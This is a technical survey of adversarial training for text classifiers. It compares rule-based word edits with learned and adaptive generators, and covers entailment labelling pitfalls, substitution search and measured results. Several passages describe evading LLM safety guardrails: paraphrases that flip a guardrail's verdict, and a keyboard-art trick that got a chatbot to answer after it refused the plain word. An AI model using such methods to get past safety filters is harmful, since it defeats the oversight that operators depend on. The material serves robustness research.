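# Adversarial training of text classifiers with learned generators and with rule-based perturbations: what each adds to robustness

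## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and two sources of training data

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text or to a pair of texts. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news by topic or screen messages to a chatbot. Developers train classifiers on labelled examples, and a classifier that does well on new examples of the same sort can still fail when someone rewords an input slightly. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on the original data (the labelled examples available at the start) and on further examples meant to be hard for it. These can come from fixed rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym from a dictionary, or from a neural network that writes new text. Rules take little computation and are predictable, but they produce only a narrow range of changes, while a network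 can write almost anything, including examples with the wrong label.

### Two classifiers and how they fail

Textual entailment, for example, is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The premise "A man is playing soccer" entails "A man is playing a game", contradicts "Nobody is playing soccer" and is neutral towards "The man is winning".

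*AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) reports two mistakes by the Decomposable Attention Model, a 2016 classifier that was among the best of its day. Given the premise "The red box is in the blue box", the model labelled "The blue box is in the red box" as entailed, with a score of 92.1%. Given a premise that a dog did not eat all of the chickens, it labelled the claim that the dog ate all of them as entailed, with a score of 56.5%. The model's design probably explains the first mistake. It matches each word of the hypothesis with words of the premise, compares the matched pairs and adds up the comparisons, and the two box sentences contain exactly the same words.

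A guardrail classifier marks the prompts or responses of a language model as safe or unsafe. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, write it as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all texts. In an example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B correctly marks a request for a tutorial on creating a computer virus as unsafe. It should mark a question about organizing a child's birthday party as safe. Both kinds of error matter. A guardrail that relies on single words may block a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a guardrail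 to compare a harmless reading of each prompt with a harmful one before classifying it.

Guardrails are newer and much larger than the 2016 entailment model, but rewording a response can still change their verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guardrail that counts scores above 0.5 as safe. It gives the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos then paraphrased responses automatically and counted how often at least one paraphrase moved the score across 0.5, for six open guardrails. Fewer than 1% of responses first scored as confidently safe flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those first scored as confidently unsafe. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were in the unsafe group.

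### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true label is clear to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to spam filters in 2004. Much of the later theory concerns images, where an attacker can add noise too faint to see.

Changes to text can't be hidden in this way. Words are discrete, and a reader can notice any change, so the attacker has to preserve the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, which presents a software toolkit for attacks of this kind. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an automated attack, TextFooler, replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the result negative with 100%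 confidence.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the task. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack on a BERT news classifier replaces "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate". Neither swap changes the article's topic. In an entailment pair, however, replacing "Congress" with "Senate" could change the true label, since the Senate can pass a bill that Congress as a whole has not.

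Ivgi and Berant (2021) define robustness formally in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. For a text $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of permitted edits that preserve its label. A classifier is robust at $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and gives every member of $S(x)$ that same label. Any member that gets a different label is an adversarial example. $S(x)$ is often the set of all texts obtainable by replacing up to 10% or 20% of the words with listed synonyms. Even a 20-word sentence has about 3.2 million variants if each word has five synonyms and at most four words are replaced.

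### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test data. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered or written. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that change a correct decision into a wrong one. If the attacker tries every input that the classifier gets right, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

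Morris and colleagues trained a small LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on 3,000 sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean text and 2.2% under attack by TextFooler, an attack success rate of about 97%.

The flip rate that Pinneri and Louizos report differs from an attack success rate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guardrails that receive retrieved documents along with the prompt, separates flips that make a right answer wrong from flips that make a wrong answer right. Only the first kind is a success for an attacker, so a reader needs the true labels to convert a flip rate into an attack success rate.

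Published figures for robust accuracy are usually too high, because a text can have millions of permitted variants and an attack that can't try them all may miss an adversarial example. Ivgi and Berant therefore treat their figures as upper bounds, even though they attacked each text with two search methods. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) adds a lower bound by calculating how far any combination of permitted substitutions could move the classifier's output.

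### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss. The usual loss is $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label $y$ of the text $x$. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

One way to bring altered texts into training is to sample them and minimize the average:

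$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{g\sim \mu}\; L(\theta, g(x), y) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the labelled texts come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. An edit $g$ is a function that turns one text into another, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the developer draws edits, for instance "pick a random word and a random synonym". Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the altered input as $x+\delta$, which suits images, where $\delta$ is a pattern of noise. The notation $g(x)$, from *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022), suits text better because numerical noise can't be added directly to words.

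The alternative is to minimize the loss on the worst permitted text:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max form standard through its work on images. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the member $x'$ of $S(x)$ with the highest loss. The outer minimization is the training, which changes $\theta$ to make that loss low.

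Suppose a sentence has ten permitted rewrites, nine with a loss of 0.05 and one with a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.345 and the maximum is 3. A developer who samples four of the ten will miss the bad rewrite six times in ten, and if only a handful of rewrites among millions are bad, sampling will almost never find one. A worst-case loss near zero means that no permitted rewrite fools the classifier on those texts. That guarantee covers only the rewrites in $S(x)$, and it requires finding the true maximum, whereas a search usually finds a lower value.

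Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training also overreacts to rare perturbations, because a single harmful one counts as much as a hundred, and that it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. NIST reports the same loss of accuracy. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from images.

When a neural network writes the texts, the maximization runs over the network's parameters. Deng and colleagues write the objective for their guardrail as

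$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $p_\phi$ is the generator with parameters $\phi$, and $\tilde{x}$ is a text that it writes to carry the label $y$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator has drifted from a reference version $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift counts against it. The set $S(x)$ has disappeared, and the penalty on drift only partly replaces it. Nothing in the formula ensures that $y$ is still the true label of $\tilde{x}$.

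### Where the text comes from, and whether it depends on the classifier

Choosing between rules and a generator involves two separate decisions. The first is where the training text comes from. In a rule-based perturbation, a hand-written rule or a lexical resource determines in advance both the edit and the label of the edited text. A learned generator is a neural model that writes new training examples. The second decision is whether the current classifier's mistakes affect which examples go into training. Rules and generators can each be used with or without this feedback.

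| Source of the text | Ignores the current classifier | Responds to the current classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or lexical resource | A fixed negation rule | A search over synonym lists |
| Neural model | A fixed paraphrasing model | A generator trained on the classifier's errors |

The negation rule comes from AdvEntuRe, which combines such rules with a trained generator. The rule turns "A person crossed" into "A person did not cross" and labels the pair a contradiction, regardless of which classifier is being trained.

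A synonym search also takes its replacements from a fixed list, but it uses the classifier to choose among them. It runs the classifier on the text with the candidate replacements, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the true label, and repeats the search from the modified text.

Pinneri and Louizos used a fixed paraphrasing model, Qwen 1.5 4B, which received no feedback from the guardrails. They then trained each guardrail to give all paraphrases of a response a common score, so their method needs no new labels. Deng and colleagues instead updated their generator to prefer texts that the classifier had just mislabelled over texts that it had labelled correctly. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, gave their generator a reward equal to the classifier's loss. An adaptive generator is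 a learned generator that developers update on the current classifier's errors, as in these last two studies.

Adversarial training methods differ in how closely their examples track the classifier as it changes. Ivgi and Berant distinguish offline from online training. In offline training, the developer attacks a finished classifier once and trains a new one on the results, so the new classifier learns from examples that target the old one. In online training, half of every batch consists of new attacks on the classifier as it stands at that step. TextAttack falls between the two and regenerates its examples periodically.

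If an adaptive generator beats a fixed negation rule, the gain might come from the richer text or from the feedback, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The two methods can also differ in label correctness, which is the share of generated examples whose assigned label is the true one, and in the mixing ratio, $\alpha$, which is the number of generated examples per original example in training. A generator with better text but worse labels, or with more examples, may win or lose for reasons that have little to do with where the text came from.

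### Three kinds of test

The easiest test is to measure accuracy on ordinary labelled examples held back from training, which is called clean accuracy. Papers on guardrails often report F1 instead, a score that combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were in fact unsafe. Even without an attacker, the choice of data matters a good deal. Islam and colleagues trained one version of their guardrail on a dataset called AEGIS2.0, and it reached an F1 of 88.0 on that dataset's test prompts but 70.4 on those of another, ToxicChat. The version they trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 on the ToxicChat test prompts.

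Automated attacks use a program to alter the test inputs. Some apply a fixed list of edits, as *Evasion Attacks* (2026) does. Others search for edits that fool the particular classifier under attack, which is a harder test. Either way, the result holds only for one set of edits and one method of choosing among them. When Morris and colleagues trained their LSTM against TextFooler, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Its accuracy also fell from 64.6% to 55.8% under HotFlip, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients to pick word swaps. HotFlip's success rate still dropped from about 16% to about 10%. The network had become harder to fool on the sentences it classified correctly, but it classified fewer sentences correctly, so a paper that reported only the success rate would present a loss of accuracy as an improvement.

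Human attackers can rewrite the whole message or try something that the designer of a synonym search did not anticipate. NIST describes a trick in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain word then answers. NIST also summarizes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimization. The detector works on images of web pages, so the finding applies to text only by analogy, but it gives a reason to doubt that the attacks researchers find easiest to program are the ones a deployed classifier will face.

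## How to write rule-based perturbations and label them

A rule-based perturbation pairs an edit with a label. Kang and colleagues write the edit as a function $f_\rho$ and the label as $g_\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fact behind the rule, such as "vehicle is a more general word for car". The function is partial, which means that it returns a result only for sentences that meet a condition, in this case containing the word "car". Applied to a sentence $s$, the rule either fails or produces a training example

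$$(s,\; f_\rho(s),\; g_\rho).$$

A rule that replaces "car" with "vehicle" turns "A man is driving the car" into "A man is driving the vehicle" and labels the pair "entails".

In textual entailment, the label describes how the original sentence relates to the edited one. A classifier that reads one text at a time, such as a sentiment classifier, needs rules that preserve the label, so that "Great film!" gets the same label as "Great movie!". In both cases, the rule's author chooses the label before seeing the sentences the rule will apply to, and one bad choice can mislabel thousands of examples.

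### Three lexical resources and one hand-written rule

Kang and colleagues took most of their rules from three existing resources. WordNet is a hand-built dictionary that groups synonyms and links them to opposites and to more general words. PPDB is a large collection of paraphrases. SICK is an entailment dataset in which many pairs differ by a single phrase, so comparing the two sentences gives a pattern "replace $x$ with $y$", which gets the pair's label. They also wrote one rule themselves, NEGATE.

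| Source | Number of rules | Example of an edit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, more general word | about 116,000 for all WordNet relations | car → vehicle | entails |
| WordNet, synonym | (included above) | air → atmosphere | entails |
| WordNet, antonym | (included above) | hate → love | contradicts |
| PPDB | 24,273 | bike → motorcycle | entails |
| SICK | 12,508 | woods → wooden area | label of the SICK pair |
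| NEGATE | 1 | is crossing → is not crossing | contradicts |

The size of PPDB depends on which paraphrases one counts. The figure of 24,273 covers single-word paraphrases in the smallest release. An appendix to the same paper gives 6,977,679 rules, and its examples include phrases such as "because of" → "due to". The appendix count for SICK, 12,511, nearly matches the one in the main text.

WordNet and PPDB rules also require the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the WordNet rules edit only nouns and verbs. The direction of a WordNet edit matters because replacing "car" with "vehicle" preserves truth in a plain sentence, but the reverse does not. Kang and colleagues define the rule in the correct direction, but their appendix gives "car" → "cabin car" as an example of an entailing edit. A cabin car is a railway caboose, so that edit goes from the general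 to the specific.

The NEGATE rule inserts "not" after a form of "be" if the sentence contains one. Otherwise, it adds "do not" or "did not", depending on the tense, and adjusts the verb. Kang and colleagues found that this one rule covered most cases. However, it ignores the subject of the sentence, so it turns "Some people are dancing" into "Some people are not dancing" and labels the pair a contradiction, even though both sentences can be true at once.

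### When context reverses the label

The car rule also fails in "A man is not driving the car". He may be driving a truck, so the sentence does not entail "A man is not driving a vehicle". The reverse inference holds, because someone who is not driving a vehicle is not driving a car.

Linguists call a position in a sentence upward monotone if replacing the word there with a more general one preserves truth, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. Many downward positions occur in sentences without the word "not". *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) gives "Every x laughed" and "There is no time for x" as downward examples and "Some x are allergic to wheat" as an upward one. Two reversals of direction cancel out. In MacCartney and Manning's example from *An extended model of natural logic*, "Nobody can enter without pants" entails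 "Nobody can enter without clothes", because "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction once. Neither kind of replacement is safe for the noun after "most". For example, "Most humans talk" neither entails nor contradicts "Most animals talk".

Kang and colleagues deliberately ignore context and leave a context-sensitive version for later work. This probably does little harm on SNLI, the large dataset of image captions that they mainly used, because by their count only 2.11% of its training examples contain a negation word. They also wrote NEGATE because these words are so rare.

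A cheap repair is to tighten the condition, so that the rule refuses any sentence with "not", "no", "every", "if" or "without". The classifier then gets no practice with word replacement in just those sentences where the logic is hardest. The more ambitious repair is to compute the label from the sentence, replacing the constant $g_\rho$ with a function $g_\rho(s)$. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*, did this in four steps:

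1. Find a word that sets the direction, such as "some", "no" or "if".
2. Use a syntactic parse to locate the phrases it governs, and work out whether each position is upward or downward.
3. Replace a word there with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, or drop a modifier, and assign the label that the direction implies.
4. Swap the two sentences to obtain a second pair, with the label neutral.

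Yanaka and colleagues generated about 36,000 pairs, of which 21,192 test downward inferences. They started from a corpus with word senses and syntax already marked, much of it checked by hand, so the method needs much more than a word list.

Their results suggest that classifiers make the same mistake as the context-blind rule. On 30 downward test problems, the answers of a BERT classifier trained only on MultiNLI, a general entailment dataset, had a correlation of −0.675 with the correct ones. Most of its answers would have been right in an upward position. Adding HELP to the training data raised the correlation to 0.298 and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI only from 84.6% to 84.4%. However, *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) reports that when downward examples made up more than half of the training set, BERT's accuracies on upward and downward problems switched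 places. A rule set that only moves from specific to general could similarly reduce accuracy on downward problems.

### When two sentences describe the same event

The labels for NEGATE and the antonym rules also assume that both sentences describe the same situation. "A person crossed" and "A person did not cross" contradict each other only if they concern the same person on the same occasion. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same boat and neutral if they may refer to different boats.

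In practice, annotators settle on a convention. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that agreement on MultiNLI was nearly as high as on SNLI, although its developers had expected disagreement on this point. According to *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025), most entailment datasets assume that both sentences refer to the same things. NEGATE's label is therefore reasonable for a classifier that will see pairs of this kind, but much less so for one that compares statements from two unrelated documents, where "a person" may refer to different people. MacCartney and Manning apply strict logic, under which "someone was early" and "someone was late" are compatible, while "everyone was early" excludes "everyone was late".

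### Adding an edit to an existing example

An original sentence and its edited copy differ by a word or so, which makes the pair easy to classify. Kang and colleagues call such pairs first-order examples. To get harder ones, they start from a labelled pair, with premise $p$, hypothesis $h$ and label $c$, edit the hypothesis, and pair the result with the original premise:

$$(p,\; f_\rho(h),\; c \oplus g_\rho).$$

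Suppose the premise is "A man is playing soccer" and the hypothesis is "A man is playing a game". Replacing "man" with "person" in the hypothesis gives "A person is playing a game". The premise still entails this sentence but shares fewer words with it. Kang and colleagues call the new pair a second-order example. The operation $\oplus$ combines the two labels as follows.

| Original pair | Edit entails | Edit contradicts | Edit is neutral |
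|---|---|---|---|
| entails | entails | contradicts | neutral |
| contradicts | undefined | undefined | neutral |
| neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |

The entries "entails" and "contradicts" in the top row follow from the definitions. If $h$ is true whenever $p$ is, and the edited hypothesis is true whenever $h$ is, then the edited hypothesis is true whenever $p$ is. By the same argument, if the edited hypothesis is false whenever $h$ is true, then it is false whenever $p$ is true.

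All five neutral entries in the table can be wrong. In an example for the top right entry, "A dog sleeps" entails "An animal sleeps", and "An animal sleeps" is neutral towards "A dog sleeps". Combining the two steps gives "A dog sleeps" as both premise and hypothesis. The table labels that pair neutral, but the correct label is entailment because every sentence entails itself.

This case needs an edit with a neutral label, which among the rules only SICK patterns supply. The bottom row affects every neutral pair in the original data. For example, the premise "A man is driving a vehicle" and the hypothesis "A man is driving a car" are a neutral pair, because the vehicle could be a truck. The ordinary car rule turns the hypothesis into an exact copy of the premise, so the correct label is entailment, but the table again gives neutral. The error arises when an edit removes the detail that made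 the hypothesis uncertain. Most edits to neutral pairs don't do this. If the hypothesis is "The man is winning", replacing "man" with a synonym leaves it neutral.

The table labels a pair neutral when the relation between its sentences is unknown, although neutral is itself a relation. Kang and colleagues adapted the table from an operation in natural logic, a theory of inference that works on ordinary sentences. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014), which they cite, uses the symbol # for the uninformative relation, which holds between any two expressions. Kang and colleagues use the same symbol for neutral. MacCartney and Manning distinguish seven relations between sentences, and in their version of the operation, entailment followed by independence can give entailment, exclusion or independence. Their program simplifies every uncertain result to independence. This is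 safe in a program that draws inferences, because the program only misses some valid ones, but in a training set it teaches the classifier that a valid inference is invalid.

The simplest fix is to discard the neutral results. Kang and colleagues in effect did this for SciTail, a dataset drawn from science questions and labeled only with entails and neutral. They treated SciTail's neutral label as contradicts and ignored generated examples labeled neither entails nor contradicts. This removes all five doubtful entries.

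Another improvement is to record true synonyms as equivalent instead of just entailing. In MacCartney and Manning's system, combining equivalence with any relation leaves that relation unchanged, so a synonym swap in the hypothesis of a contradictory pair would yield a contradiction, where the table has "undefined". The gain would be larger for edits to the premise. Kang and colleagues also combine an edited premise with the original hypothesis, but four of the nine results are undefined and the other five are neutral. When the premise entails both its edited version and the hypothesis, nothing follows about how those two relate, unless the edited premise means the same as the original, in which case it still entails the hypothesis.

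### Wrong senses and awkward sentences

A simple substitution rule can pick the wrong sense of a word, because it replaces strings of letters while a dictionary relates senses. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the synonym rule changes "a dirt bike rider catches some air going off a large hill" to "catches some atmosphere". The part-of-speech check does not help, since both words are nouns. The PPDB rule produces a "dirt motorcycle rider", and NEGATE produces "a dirt bike rider do not catch some air", with the wrong form of the verb. Kang and colleagues present these outputs as reasonable, and a person can still guess the intended meaning, but "catches some atmosphere" no longer describes a jump.

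Better linguistic annotation only partly solves the problem. Yanaka and colleagues had word senses for their sentences, or estimated them where they were missing, and still judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural. One pair contains the sentence "You have no driving happening", because WordNet lists "happening" as a more general word for "experience". They kept such pairs in the training data. An awkward sentence can have a correct label, so naturalness and label correctness need separate checks. Developers need human readers to find out how often synonym swaps change the meaning.

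### Edits to spelling

Character-level rules swap, delete, insert or replace letters. The altered text usually keeps the original label, on the assumption that a reader will still understand it despite the typo. These rules need no dictionary, and they suit settings where people misspell words by accident or to evade a filter. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes one such method, DeepWordBug, whose developers tested it on tasks including sentiment analysis and spam detection. HotFlip, the gradient-based attack on the LSTM described earlier, can also replace single characters.

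Changing a single letter can change the true label. Replacing the last letter of "now" turns "The man is now asleep" into "The man is not asleep". This has the same effect as NEGATE, but the spelling rule would keep the old label. It is therefore sensible to reject misspellings that are themselves dictionary words. Even then, the result may be hard to read. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) show a character edit that changes "What has been the result" to "What haL been the result" and object that it makes the question nonsensical. Their objection seems too strict for a spam filter, which must handle odd spellings, but fair for a system that will mostly see edited prose. For edits to whole words, *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) reports that HotFlip's developers called for constraints such as similar meaning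 and an unchanged part of speech.

### Rules distilled from a paraphrasing model

So far, a person has had to think of every rule or find it in a dictionary. Ribeiro and colleagues used a neural model to propose edits, then turned them into rules that a person can read and reject. They call these semantically equivalent adversarial rules.

The process starts with paraphrases. A translation system translates a sentence $x$ into Portuguese and French and back into English, which yields many candidate rewordings $x'$, each with a probability. Raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the system returns the sentence unchanged:

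$$S(x, x') = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right).$$

The method accepts a paraphrase $x'$ as equivalent to the original sentence if its score is at least 0.0008, a threshold fitted to crowd workers' judgements, so a paraphrase can be about 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. It then keeps the accepted paraphrases that change the classifier's prediction.

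Next, the program extracts rules from the edit. Changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" yields the rule What → Which, as well as narrower rules that include the neighbouring word (What color → Which color) or its part of speech (What NOUN → Which NOUN). The program discards any rule that preserves meaning in fewer than 90% of cases by the score above. What → Which fails that test because it also produces "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, the program picks a small set that causes many errors with little overlap, and a person makes the final choice.

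The method found trivial-looking rules that caused errors in a fastText sentiment classifier for film reviews. Replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% of the classifier's correct predictions wrong, and replacing "is" with "was" made 4% wrong. Neither edit changes a review's sentiment, but replacing "is" with "was" could change the true label of an entailment pair.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules. On the sentiment task, these experts' rules flipped 3.3% of correct predictions, while the automatic rules they accepted as preserving meaning flipped 10.9%. The experts took 12.9 minutes on average to write rules and 5.4 to review the automatic ones. To write rules, they had to think of edits that preserve meaning and guess where the classifier was weak, and the automatic search spares them both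 tasks.

Human review is still necessary. The experts accepted an average of about 17 of 20 proposed rules for sentiment, but fewer than 9 of 20 for a system that answers questions about pictures. They rejected a rule that replaces "on" with "in", which turns "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?" but also turns "What is on?" into "What is in?". The score is too lenient towards changed prepositions and favours common words.

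To repair the sentiment classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues applied 16 widely accepted rules to its training data and retrained it. Its error rate on reviews edited by those rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, while its error rate on ordinary reviews went from 22.1% to 21.3%, a change no larger than retraining alone might cause. The same rules produced both the training examples and the test, so the result shows that the classifier learned to ignore these edits, but not that it became robust to others.

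### What rules add and what they miss

Rules can supply facts that the original data lacks. Kang and colleagues note that SNLI contains the inference from "two men" to "people" but not from "two dogs" to "animals", which WordNet provides. Such facts matter most when there are few labelled examples, which is also where Kang and colleagues report the largest accuracy gains.

The quality of rule-based edits also does not depend on the amount of training data. A synonym rule produces the same sentence whether the training set has 200 examples or 500,000, whereas a neural generator trained on little data produces noisy text. Even with the full SNLI data, Kang and colleagues' generator produced "a person is in a blue dog is in a park".

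A third advantage is that people can read the rules. A developer can list them, count how often each one applies, and delete a bad one, then retrain only the classifier. It is much harder to find out which changes a neural generator never makes.

Rules cover only the changes that someone thought of and could specify. NEGATE, for example, inserts "not" but never produces "seldom" or "hardly". Distilled rules escape this limit only in part, because translation models tend to keep sentence structure. In the sentiment task, the paraphrases that Ribeiro and colleagues generated differed from the original by 9 characters on average, while those that crowd workers wrote differed by 43. The method is also restricted to single sentences because the paraphrasing models were inaccurate on longer texts.

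Some changes are easy to think of but hard to turn into a rule. NEGATE addresses the entailment classifier's mistake about the dog and the chickens, but none of Kang and colleagues' rules addresses its mistake about the two boxes. That would take a rule that swaps two noun phrases, and the correct label for a swap depends on the verb or preposition that connects them. Swapping the boxes in "The red box is in the blue box" gives a contradiction. If the red box is next to the blue box, the swapped sentence is entailed, and if the red box belongs to the owner of the blue box, it is neutral. A correct rule would need information about how every verb and preposition behaves when its arguments are swapped, which WordNet's synonyms, antonyms and more general words do not provide.

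## How to train on the worst case within a fixed set of edits

A developer with a list of synonyms can use a program to search for the combination of swaps that hurts the classifier most, rather than applying swaps at random. Alternatively, the program can calculate a limit on the harm that any combination could do.

Suppose a classifier gives each word in a review a weight, adds up the weights and subtracts 0.15. It labels the review positive if the result is above zero. One review contains "good" (weight 1.0) and "well" (0.6), and its other words have weight zero. The synonym list allows "decent" (0.4) or "fine" (0.1) for "good", and "nicely" (0.5) or "ably" (−0.2) for "well". Counting the original, that makes nine variants, with these scores:

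| | well | nicely | ably |
|---|---|---|---|
| **good** | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| **decent** | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| **fine** | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

Only "fine" with "ably" changes the label, and a random draw picks that pair one time in nine. A search that changes one word at a time finds it in four trials, by trying both replacements for "good" and keeping "fine", then trying both for "well" and keeping "ably". Computing a bound requires no trials. The lowest weights available in the two positions are 0.1 and −0.2, and subtracting 0.15 from their sum gives −0.25. If that number had been above zero, no variant could have changed the label.

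The amount of computation avoided grows quickly with text length. Ten words with six options each give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, variants, but a search of this kind tries only 50 replacements, and computing the bound means comparing only 60 weights. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset have a median of $10^{31}$ variants under the synonym lists in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

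In this example, the search and the bound both give the exact worst case, because each word contributes separately to the score. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so a search may stop short of the worst variant and a bound may overshoot it:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{search}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \bar{L}(\theta, x, y).$$

Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the quantity on the left. Certified training minimizes the bound $\bar{L}$ on the right.

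### How a substitution search works

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a search called A2T that is cheap enough to use in training. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ that represents each word, and rank the words by the size of this gradient, $I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$. A large value means that a small change to the word's vector would change the loss a lot.
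2. Take the top-ranked word and look up its nearest neighbours in a table of counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. Discard any neighbour with a different part of speech. Also discard any that makes the whole text too dissimilar to the original, according to a small language model, DistilBERT.
4. Make a replacement and move down the ranking until the classifier's label changes or the words run out.

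TextFooler, the older attack that A2T speeds up, ranks words by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the classifier. A 300-word review therefore needs about 300 runs before any word is replaced. A2T ranks the words by gradient instead, which takes one forward and one backward pass. TextFooler also checks similarity with a larger sentence encoder that can use 9 GB of GPU memory. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took TextFooler 17,268 seconds. Switching only the ranking to gradients cut that to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T took 5,988.

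A variant, A2T-MLM, takes its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. The attacks BERT-Attack and BAE do the same. These replacements usually fit the grammar, but the model might well fill the gap in "The film was ___" with "bad" where the original had "good". Counter-fitted neighbours are more likely to keep the meaning but can read oddly in context.

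### Results of training against the search

Yoo and Qi trained BERT for one pass through the original data and then for three passes with attacks. Before each pass with attacks, they attacked training examples until the number of successful attacks reached 20% of the number of original examples. They then attacked 1,000 test examples from each of four datasets: IMDB, MR (single sentences from film reviews), Yelp (customer reviews) and SNLI. In the table, arrows go from results with ordinary training to results with A2T, and all figures are percentages.

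| Dataset | Success rate of A2T | Success rate of TextFooler | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after A2T-MLM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 93.1 |
| MR | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 83.8 |
| Yelp | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 96.3 → 96.7 | 95.9 |
| SNLI | 53.3 → 15.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 | 90.3 → 90.2 | 87.9 |

A2T attacks succeeded much less often on every dataset, and clean accuracy barely fell. TextFooler still succeeded on most texts. It filters its edits less strictly than A2T does, so some of its successes probably change the meaning of the text, and robustness training should not prevent those.

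Training on A2T-MLM examples lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that the masked language model often changes the meaning of the text, which makes the old label wrong. They see a sign of this on IMDB, where A2T fooled the stronger RoBERTa model less often than BERT (34.3% versus 42.9%), but A2T-MLM fooled it more often (81.5% versus 76.6%). If a swap turns a good review into a bad one, a classifier that labels the new text correctly still counts as fooled.

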